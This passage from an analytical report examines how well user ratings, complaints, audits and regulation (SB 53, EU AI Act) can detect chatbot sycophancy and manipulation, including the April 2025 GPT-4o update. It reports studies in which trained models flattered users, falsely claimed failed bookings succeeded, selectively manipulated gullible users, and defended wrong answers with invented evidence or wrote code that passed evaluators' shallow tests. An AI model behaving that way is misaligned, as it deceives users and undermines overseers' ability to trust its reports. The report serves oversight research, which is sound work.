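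The people who rate conversations are also self-selected. Suppose 40% of users in flagged conversations dislike what the chatbot did, but only 1% of them rate it, while 4% of the satisfied users do. About 86% of the ratings would then be thumbs-up. This would distort the comparison only if unhappy users were less likely to rate flagged conversations than other ones, which is plausible. Someone whose code won't run may click thumbs-down at once, while someone who grows uneasy about a personal conversation may just leave. Noshin and colleagues found that some people who recognised sycophancy stopped talking to the chatbot about anything but practical tasks, so they would no longer be rating personal conversations.

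In some cases the user may have been right and the classifier wrong. In one group of flagged conversations, Claude confidently agreed that a user's spouse was abusive after hearing only the user's side. Claude had no basis for certainty, and the classifier was right to treat that as a risk. But some of those marriages probably were abusive, and the user knew far more about the marriage than either model did. The classifier had only one conversation to assess, so it could not tell whether the user had held the same view for years or later regretted acting on it. It also came from the same family of models as Claude, so it may have missed some of the same problems.

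Finally, the button recorded whether users approved, not whether they thought Claude had confirmed something without evidence or made a decision they would rather have made themselves. In the trials by Ibrahim and colleagues, people gave very different answers about the same conversation depending on whether they were asked about validation or the quality of the advice. Users might therefore have recognised more than their thumbs-up clicks showed. The study is good evidence that an overseer should not treat approval as a sign of safety, but it does not measure how well users can detect manipulation.

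### When approval becomes a training signal

Companies also use people's approval to train chatbots. In a common method, they first use people's choices between replies to train a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the model scores highly. If people approve of disempowering replies, this process could make such replies more common.

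Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used Claude to generate 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which ones were disempowering. The researchers then selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from batches of different sizes. Selecting from a larger batch imitates stronger training, because the preference model's scores have more influence over the result.

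Suppose half of the possible replies to a conversation are disempowering. A model whose choices were unrelated to disempowerment would pick a disempowering reply half the time, whatever the batch size. A model that avoided such replies whenever it could would pick one from a batch of five only about 3% of the time, when all five were disempowering.

Anthropic's preference model behaved much more like a model indifferent to disempowerment. Choosing from larger batches did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies. The model did not show the clear tilt found in users' ratings, but training a chatbot to score well with it would probably not remove the behaviour. Opus sometimes judged near-identical replies differently, which could have hidden a modest preference. The researchers had also picked unusually difficult conversations, so the result may not apply to ordinary use.

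Training directly on users' ratings could do more damage, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user didn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

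In another setting, users told the chatbot about urges, such as to take drugs or steal. The researchers made a small minority of users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge. Their background information included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

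Both users and outside reviewers can miss this targeting. The affected users give favourable ratings, and an auditor who reads conversations at random will rarely see theirs. If 2% of conversations are affected, an auditor who reads 50 has about a 36% chance of seeing none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped somewhat, but in some cases the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

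These users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the gullible ones to be exploitable. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen with real customers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on human approval, to train small models to answer questions about long passages and write computer programs. Human evaluators then judged whether the models' work was correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the work was hardly more often correct.

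The evaluators also became worse at catching mistakes. With one version of the training, they accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. These figures cover only questions the model got wrong both times, so the increase wasn't caused by harder questions. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. In the programming task, the share of incorrect programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points after training. Evaluators typically ran only two or three simple tests, and the model had learned to write faulty programs that passed them.

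These evaluators were more like auditors than users. They had no conversation to keep going, were paid more for correct verdicts, and could consult the passage or run the program. Their time limits were tight, since few people could read a passage of several thousand words in three minutes. But a company's reviewers may also have only minutes per conversation. A company that rewards a chatbot for work that looks right to hurried people can make both outside review and users' ratings less reliable.

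*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes how much training on approval is to blame for sycophancy. It traces sycophancy through each stage of training in models whose developers have released the whole process. It finds that sycophancy arises mainly in the first two stages, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example replies, before any training on preferences. This is a reason not to attribute sycophancy in general to users' tastes. But in the usual third stage, models learn from annotators' choices between pairs of replies, not from live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI used as an additional reward for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

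## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. It explained the failure in two statements, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI says it did not intend. Users in a trial had liked the model, while some staff who talked to it had thought something was off. The case is therefore evidence both for and against relying on people who talk to a model to detect manipulation.

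### How the update came to flatter

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had made five major updates to it since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies on things like whether an answer is correct and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

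Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 20%, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If another change raises that weight to 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply wins whenever the weight is above one-third, so two changes that are harmless separately can together make a model sycophantic.

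### What the checks before release found

OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but the tests missed the update's sycophancy because none of them measured it, even though the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. A test for sycophancy was possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*.

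OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small sample of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidates this way. Users preferred the replies of one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

This trial could hardly check the training independently, because both favored whatever users liked, including flattery. A small trial can also miss rare harm. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a fault that hurt one user in 10,000 would affect 50,000 people, but only about one person in a trial of 10,000.

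Before each launch, expert testers also spend a lot of time talking to the new model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said the April update felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. If the employees are right, though, the testers had identified the fault and the company overruled them, which is worse than failing to interpret a vague unease.

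OpenAI released HH because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The testers were participants, since they talked with the model, but they had many of an auditor's advantages. They knew the company's rules and earlier versions of the model, and their job was to judge the model rather than to get help from it. They were more like Hartwig's trained interrogators than like ordinary users in these respects.

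Their success is hard to assess, however, because OpenAI has not said how often testers raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

### From release to withdrawal

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI released the update to all users |
| 27 April | Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted a problem, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions |
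| 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | All users had the older version by late that day, and OpenAI published its first statement |
| 2 May | OpenAI published its second statement |

Altman wrote that recent updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that OpenAI had restored the older version for everyone by late Tuesday.

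Complaints had begun almost at once. When one person told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication, its reply began "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). Another user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a third who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. The opening post of *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, called the flattery "manipulation".

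At least two of these exchanges were deliberate tests by people who knew what a sensible reply would look like. This makes them good evidence of how the chatbot behaved, but they reveal little about how many users it misled, because the testers weren't fooled.

The outcry also doesn't show that most users disliked the update. If one weekly user in a thousand had complained, that would have been half a million people, but the average rating would barely have moved. OpenAI didn't report in either statement that ratings fell after the release. It monitored usage and internal signals as well as user feedback that weekend, so public complaints may not have been the only reason it acted.

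Three groups of people talked to this model and sent OpenAI quite different information:

| Who | What they were doing | What OpenAI learned | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the trial | Getting help with their own questions | They liked the replies and came back | Approval does not show why they approved |
| Expert testers | Comparing the model with written rules and earlier versions | The model felt slightly off | Their false-alarm rate is unknown |
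| Users who shared screenshots | Using the chatbot, or trying to catch it out | Specific examples of bad replies | They picked striking examples |

Someone in the trial who got an oddly gushing reply had little to compare it with and might have blamed their own prompt, as several of the students with faulty programs did. After the release, people could see that strangers were getting gushing replies too, which made their own prompts a much less likely cause.

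OpenAI suggested in its first statement that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That may be true of users who enjoyed the flattery at first, but it does not explain the complaints that arrived on the first weekend.

People who see a shared screenshot of a chatbot's reply are outside reviewers, since they aren't the ones being praised and usually have a caption pointing out what is wrong. The public alarm over the update therefore came partly from outside review, with many readers judging an example that one user had posted. But these readers can't see earlier messages or any custom instructions that might have produced the reply. Screenshots can also show only that a chatbot sometimes behaves badly, and OpenAI would need to sample its own records to find out how often.

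Users can also supply a warning without realising it. In March 2025, before this update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from delighted users who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. The executives were puzzled, and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had put the new behaviour "on our radar". A thumbs-up from the same users would have recorded their approval but not the detail that made it worrying.

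Public complaints also caught a sudden change better than a lasting problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, though Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates had covered that version too. It kept that version to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The withdrawn update was available for less than a week, so it probably accounts for few of them. A list of cases also can't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

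### Tests that users devise

The latest version of *AI Sycophancy*, a Reddit study by Noshin and colleagues, covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. Many of the users complained and also worked out ways to test the chatbot.

One user wrote to ChatGPT as a hostile, unstable character berating someone, and it replied that this person had lashed out. The user then claimed, still in character, to be that person and to have been perfectly calm. ChatGPT praised them for being so collected.

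Users can test a chatbot without an answer key by asking the same question from opposite sides, as researchers do in a consistency test. If the chatbot tells each party to a quarrel that the other is entirely to blame, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong. One such result is weak evidence, because a chatbot that took sides at random would agree with both parties a quarter of the time, though it would do so in three quarrels out of three only about 1.6% of the time. The test also requires a new chat for each version, with memory switched off, so that the chatbot cannot connect the two. The user who played the hostile character did everything in one conversation and added a new explanation halfway through, so the result is not very conclusive.

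Users can also test a chatbot without outside help by submitting deliberately weak ideas, as the ChatGPT user with the startup did. Comparing chatbots is less conclusive. One user found that a rival chatbot flatly rejected a proposal that ChatGPT had endorsed, but the rival could have been too harsh. Watching for stock openings such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect" is even easier, but it probably produces the most false alarms because some questions deserve praise.

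Other users try to prevent sycophancy by hiding the answer they want. One recommends asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, rather than saying a banana made you feel ill and asking whether it's an allergen. This could produce a more balanced reply, but it leaves out the illness, which a doctor would want to know about.

Some people recognise the behaviour and welcome it, while others skip over the compliments. A mental health practitioner on the forum argued that GPT-4o did more than compliment people, because it acknowledged the courage it took to seek help. Another user compared its replies to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. The person quoted in the title of Caddy's *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'* (2026) evidently noticed the flattery and enjoyed it.

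Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 10% expressed positive feelings about it. These figures are very rough because they come from counting words, and the search terms for collecting posts included ordinary words such as "letter" and "press" as well as "flattery".

The forum also attracts people who have already noticed a problem, since someone who believes ChatGPT's praise has no reason to start a thread about sycophancy. The study includes 54,014 people, or about one for every 15,000 of the 800 million who were using ChatGPT each week by late 2025. It describes how some users detect sycophancy, but it can't be used to estimate what share of users do.

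### What OpenAI changed

In its second statement, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give expert testers' impressions more weight, add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on the model released that August, includes such a test. On a fixed set of messages likely to draw a bad reply, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Users supplied the conversations in these A/B tests, but the measure of sycophancy no longer depended on whether they liked the replies.

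OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same grader produced the test results, the model may partly have learned to suit that grader. The card gives no score for the withdrawn April update either, so it doesn't show whether the new test would have stopped that release.

Later system cards focus on related harms. In an October 2025 addendum, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT) and for replies to people showing signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes these tests in the standard checks but gives no sycophancy score. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, and early live measurements also suggested a decline, with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was investigating.

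OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies over a long conversation. Their results can differ from those of live trials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe replies in simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but live trials showed no increase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements on the simulated tests and on tests of whether the model misrepresents its own work to users.

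None of these measures fully replaces a sycophancy score, because a chatbot can praise the idea of a soggy cereal cafe without making anyone emotionally dependent or misreporting what it has done. The last three cards also reuse old conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, which makes good use of what users noticed but leaves out false praise they believed.

Public pressure sometimes worked against reducing flattery. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

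## What user reports can contribute to oversight

Users' complaints helped to expose OpenAI's April 2025 update because its flattery was blatant. For reports to stop subtler manipulation, users must notice it and report it, and someone with the power to change the chatbot must act. Any of these steps can fail, even the last. Some of OpenAI's testers said the update felt off, and the company released it anyway. Some kinds of manipulation are also much more likely than others to go unreported, so the reports can give a misleading picture.

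### What users notice and what they miss

Suppose a chatbot tries to manipulate 1,000 people and succeeds with half of them. Users notice 2% of the successful attempts and 40% of the failed ones, where noticing is often what made the attempt fail.

| Result of the attempt | Attempts | Share noticed | Number noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Succeeded | 500 | 2% | 10 |

Only 10 of the 210 attempts that users notice, or about 5%, succeeded. An overseer who read every complaint would mostly learn about people who had come to no harm. The estimate that users notice 2% of successful attempts could be too low, since some people recognise that a chatbot is steering them and go along with it. If users noticed 20% of successful attempts, these would make up a third of the noticed cases.

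A fall in reports is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose the number of noticed attempts halves, from 210 to 105. The company may have halved the number of attempts, in which case 250 people are now manipulated instead of 500. Or the chatbot may still be making 1,000 attempts but have become subtle enough that about 776 succeed. A company that trains its chatbot to avoid complaints could cause the second outcome unintentionally, because the training penalises only the attempts that users notice.

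### How many reports are right

Most conversations are not manipulative, so even a low rate of mistaken reports can far outnumber the genuine ones. In a second invented case, 1,000 of a million conversations are manipulative. Users notice 20% of these and report 5% of what they notice, which produces 10 genuine reports. Users also mistakenly report 0.1% of the other 999,000 conversations, which adds 999 reports, so about 1% of reports are correct.

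A random audit has the same problem. If an auditor reads 10,000 conversations picked at random, about 10 will be manipulative. With a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor flags 7 of the 10, along with about 500 that are not manipulative. The table also shows the results when the same auditor reads only the conversations that users reported.

| Method | Conversations the auditor reads | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share correct |
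|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reports alone | 0 | 10 | 999 | 1% |
| Random audit | 10,000 | 7 | 500 | 1.4% |
| Audit of reported conversations | 1,009 | 7 | 50 | 12% |

Reviewers who read the reported conversations find as much manipulation as they would in the random audit, with about a tenth of the work. At three minutes per conversation, roughly what Xu and colleagues' raters spent, the reading would take 50 hours instead of 500.

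This advantage disappears for manipulation that worked. In the first illustration, users notice 2% of successful attempts. If they report 5% of what they notice, they report 0.1% of successful attempts. Users also mistakenly report 0.1% of innocent conversations, so the auditor would find successful manipulation no faster by reading reported conversations than by reading random ones.

The random audit isn't much use for measuring how common manipulation is unless someone checks its flags. The auditor flags about 507 conversations but would flag about 500 with no manipulation, and chance could easily move that number by 20 or more. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than raising the hit rate. If a careful second look cut false alarms to 0.1% without losing any hits, about 7 of 17 flags would be correct.

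### Combining detectors

Users and an auditor together should catch more than either alone, but how much more depends on how often they miss the same cases. Suppose users miss 80% of manipulative conversations and an auditor who reads all of them misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. If users also miss every case the auditor misses, both miss 30% and the users add nothing. If their misses overlap as little as possible, both miss 10%.

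Detectors tend to miss the same cases when some manipulation is harder for everyone to detect. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of obvious manipulation and 90% of subtle manipulation, with equal numbers of each kind. Each misses half of all cases, so if their errors were independent overall, 25% would get past both. If their errors are independent only within each kind, 1% of the obvious cases and 81% of the subtle ones get past both, or 41% of the total.

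The wider results from Xu and colleagues show a similar overlap between the errors of people and an AI model. Across 952 test questions on subjects including general knowledge, long documents and deception, the model was wrong on 31.1% and the majority vote of the human raters on 50.1%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 16% of questions. The model was wrong and the majority vote right on only 8.9% of all questions, which implies that both were wrong on about 22%. The best simple rule for choosing between their answers raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to 69.3%. Much of this overlap probably arises because some subjects were harder than others. In each of the two sets of deceptive chatbot conversations, both were wrong on 4 of 60 transcripts, compared with about 2 in one set and 3 in the other if errors were independent, but these numbers are too small to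 show much.

A user and an auditor may overlap less in what they notice than two outside judges would, because they know different things, as Dana and the reviewer did. But both would miss a hidden commission that leaves no trace in the chat, and so would a third reader of the same transcript.

Combining detectors also changes the number of false alarms. An overseer who acts when either the user or the auditor raises a flag gets nearly all the false alarms of both. Requiring both flags removes most false alarms, but it would catch only 14% of the manipulation, assuming the 20% and 70% hit rates above and independent errors.

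### Public incident reports in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from AI developers and the public. Anyone can submit a report confidentially through the office's portal, which Cal OES describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Hardly any manipulation of users would qualify. Deception counts if a model uses it against its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, and this materially increases catastrophic risk. Death or bodily injury counts if it results from loss of control of a model, or from someone accessing, changing or copying its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission. Otherwise, harm to users counts only when a catastrophic risk materialises. The law defines this as a risk of killing or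 seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is an AI system doing something, without meaningful human oversight, that would be theft by false pretence if a person did it. For a swindle like that to reach the threshold, around 200,000 people would each have to lose as much as Dana invested, all in one incident.

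The law also treats public reports as less important than developers' reports. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Anyone who submits a report must explain why the incident qualifies, which a user who can see only one chat would find difficult.

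The public may learn little about what happens after a user files a report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text of SB 53 on the legal database Counsel Stack. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary, but only of incidents it has reviewed, so an unreviewed user report would not appear in it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

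SB 53 also requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them when they release a new frontier model. This is a more realistic route for a complaint about flattery, though the law does not require the developer to investigate or reply.

SB 53 was written for catastrophes, so its narrow scope is not necessarily a fault. But an overseer could not use the number of incident reports to measure how often chatbots manipulate people.

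### The European ban and the right to complain

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the European Union's AI Act as amended in July 2026. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It also bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to the relevant authority.

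The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* advise authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. An authority has to show that a company supplied or used the system, and also establish three other things and a plausible causal link between them. Users and outsiders can contribute different evidence on each.

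| What the authority has to establish | What the user may know | What others may know |
|---|---|---|
| The system used a banned technique | What the chatbot wrote to them | The chatbot's instructions, and its replies to other users |
| The technique materially distorted behaviour | What they had planned to do before the chat | How people behaved with a different version |
| The behaviour caused significant harm, or was likely to | What they lost | The losses of other users |

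Dana's case shows how much the first point depends on outside evidence. If the site operated in the EU, she could complain that its assistant had wrongly told her the fund never had a losing year. But the Commission says that a chatbot that gives false information incidentally may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has warned users about errors and added safeguards. To distinguish a sales tactic from an ordinary mistake, the authority would need to see the assistant's instructions. A loss on £4,000 also might not count as significant harm.

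The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they score well in training on human feedback. The ban could in principle cover a chatbot that has learned to flatter people into harmful decisions, but it excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

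A system that relied on complaints from the people being manipulated could not enforce this ban well. Subliminal techniques and many other manipulative techniques work without the person's awareness. People who don't know they were influenced have no grounds to complain, and those who do complain will often be people on whom the technique failed.

The Act addresses this in several ways. Complainants need not have been affected, so a relative, a consumer group or a researcher who has tested the chatbot can complain. Someone who saw through an attempt may also have a valid complaint, because the ban covers systems whose objective is to distort behaviour and that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. Authorities can also act without a complaint.

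The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for overseeing many popular chatbots. Its powers over these chatbots are new, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026. The office is generally the only authority responsible when the same company makes both the model and the product built on it, and for AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority would deal with a site like Dana's if the site used another company's model. The AI Office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and keep relevant data, and it can appoint independent auditors.

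The Commission's guidance also gives authorities a reason to look beyond individual complaints. Under the guidance, they should usually ask whether a technique would impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects, though they can consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. Experiments like the one by Sabour and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to a neutral chatbot or one with a hidden aim, would be better evidence on this than one person's account of why they bought something.

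These powers are only useful if authorities exist and look for manipulation. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name theirs. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, an undated web page, calls individuals' complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement. It lists contact points in only eight of the 27 member states, three of them provisional, though the list may have grown since. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (August 2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named its authorities, because a bill to set up supervision had lapsed when an election was called. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, said that a Dane who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

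National authorities must also report each year on the banned practices that occurred and what they did about them. If they rely mainly on complaints, a low count could mean that companies are obeying the ban or that the manipulation works well enough that users don't report it.

### The limits of reading conversations

Audits can find manipulation that nobody reports, but they require a person or software to read private conversations. Sycophancy can do serious harm when people talk about their health, a failing marriage or a belief that someone is following them, and few people would want a stranger to read those conversations. They often contain private details about a spouse or sister who never used the chatbot and had no chance to object.

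European data protection law applies alongside the AI Act. The Act lets companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias under strict conditions, but this exception does not cover detecting manipulation, so an auditor would need another legal basis to process such data for that purpose. The European Commission also advises that providers' checks for misuse should not become general monitoring of the businesses that use their systems. A company that supplies the model behind thousands of shopping assistants therefore can't treat the Act's ban on manipulation as permission to watch everything done by the shops that use them.

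Using an AI reviewer reduces the number of people who see each chat. Removing names also helps protect privacy, although a detailed account of a family quarrel can still identify the people involved. Both measures can make manipulation harder to detect. An AI reviewer may miss the same problems the chatbot does, and removing personal details can hide why the advice is bad. Dana's transcript, for example, would look harmless if every reference to her savings were deleted.

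Cost limits human audits too. In the invented example, 500 hours of reading finds seven manipulative conversations, or one for every 71 hours. AI reviewers are much cheaper, but someone still has to check what they flag. The assumed 70% hit rate may be too high for difficult material. On 64 transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which AI agents may secretly work on a harmful side task, Xu and colleagues found that the raters' majority vote was right 42.2% of the time, while the AI model was right 57.8% of the time.

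An auditor cannot recover missing context or determine how much praise a business plan deserves by reading more carefully. In such cases, the auditor could record a doubt for someone to follow up instead of making a judgment.

### Using reports to direct audits

A user report is most useful when it leads reviewers to other people's conversations. A chatbot that tries a tactic on one user will often try it on many, so a report from someone who recognized the tactic can reveal its use on people who didn't. If one of the comparison site's customers knew the fund's history and reported the false claim, a reviewer could search other chats for the same claim and find Dana's, even if she had noticed nothing wrong.

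As a rough estimate based on the first illustration, if a chatbot uses the same tactic on 100 people and half of the attempts succeed, about 21 people notice. If each of them has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 66%. If the chatbot uses the tactic on 300 people, that chance rises to about 96%. So even a very low reporting rate can expose a common tactic, provided someone reads the reports and searches for similar cases.

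Detection through user reports usually fails if the chatbot manipulates only people who are susceptible. If it uses the tactic only on 100 people who will all fall for it, about two of them will notice, and the chance of any report drops to about 10%. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings chose its targets in roughly this way, so reports from everyone else would not have revealed the manipulation.

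Random audits are therefore also needed to find manipulation that users don't report. They should include conversations that users rated highly, since someone who has adopted a false belief may be delighted with the chatbot. Auditors can also use random audits to estimate what share of manipulation users report, although this takes a large sample. If users report 1% of manipulative conversations, an auditor would have to find about 100 such conversations to expect one that a user had reported.

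An overseer could measure how often users notice manipulation more cheaply by running a trial with volunteers who know that some of the chatbots have hidden aims, but not which ones. Every volunteer would then answer the same question about manipulation. Because the volunteers would be more alert than ordinary users, the trial would probably overestimate how often people notice manipulation in everyday use.

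### Asking users later

Some users can recognise bad advice only after acting on it, like the people who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted. A company could ask users about the advice again after a week or a month. It would need to ask a random sample, because people who return to complain mostly already regret something.

Questions to users should be about things they can observe. "Did the chatbot manipulate you?" invites guesses, while "What did you do after the conversation?" and "Have you learned anything since that contradicts what it told you?" could produce facts for a reviewer to check. Users would still need to find out the relevant facts. A month later, Dana might report that she bought the fund and is happy with it, even though she has never looked up its record.

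Follow-up questions are a poor way to find individual cases when manipulation is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative and half of those attempts succeed, a survey of 10,000 users would reach only about five people who had been successfully manipulated. Such a survey would be better for comparing versions of a chatbot. If 2% of 10,000 users regretted following one version's advice and 3% of another 10,000 regretted following a second version's, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The company would have a reason to examine the second version, even though many of those regrets would have nothing to do with manipulation.

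Late reports also require someone to have kept the conversation. Keeping every conversation for a year would make these reports easier to investigate, but would create a large store of private information. Users could instead choose to save a conversation for later review when they make an important decision. The AI Office can order companies to keep data, but this helps only once the office suspects something, and some conversations may be gone by then.

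Audits can prompt user reports too. If a reviewer discovers that an assistant was secretly favouring a fund, the company or an authority could tell everyone who received that advice. They could then report whether they bought the fund and what they lost, which the transcripts do not show. Some might still defend their choice, since telling people afterwards works less well than warning them during the chat. Their account of what they did with their money would still be useful.

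### Reports from relatives and friends

People close to a user may notice a change that neither the user nor an auditor can see. They know how the user normally talks and makes decisions, and they have not been talking to the chatbot themselves.

*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes one such case, in which one of the researchers wrote elaborate instructions to make a commercial chatbot help regulate their thinking. Within 48 hours of finishing the instructions, the researcher was letting the chatbot make decisions and using its words to answer criticism without saying so. Two people who didn't know about this noticed that the researcher had stopped reasoning independently. The researcher could describe the problem accurately at the time but kept going, and recovered only after someone physically interrupted the conversation and the researcher took medication to sleep.

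This is a single case, and one of the two observers later helped write the paper. The researcher has bipolar disorder, and Cheng and Song cannot rule out that a hypomanic episode caused some or all of the behaviour. The chatbot also had no hidden aim. The case illustrates what a bystander can notice, but it cannot show how often bystanders would notice manipulation or how often they would be wrong.

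Relatives can easily be wrong. A parent may blame a chatbot when an adult child changes religion or leaves a marriage after years of thought. Relatives also see only users who talk to them, and someone who spends every evening with a chatbot may have few people left who would notice a change. A worried sister who can't use a rating button inside the chat can still use the EU's right to complain.

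A company that accepts reports from relatives also has to protect users from those relatives. A controlling partner could claim to be worried in order to find out what the user has been telling the chatbot. The company could review the chatbot's behaviour, or ask the user's permission to have a person read the conversation, without telling the relative what was said or whether the user has an account.
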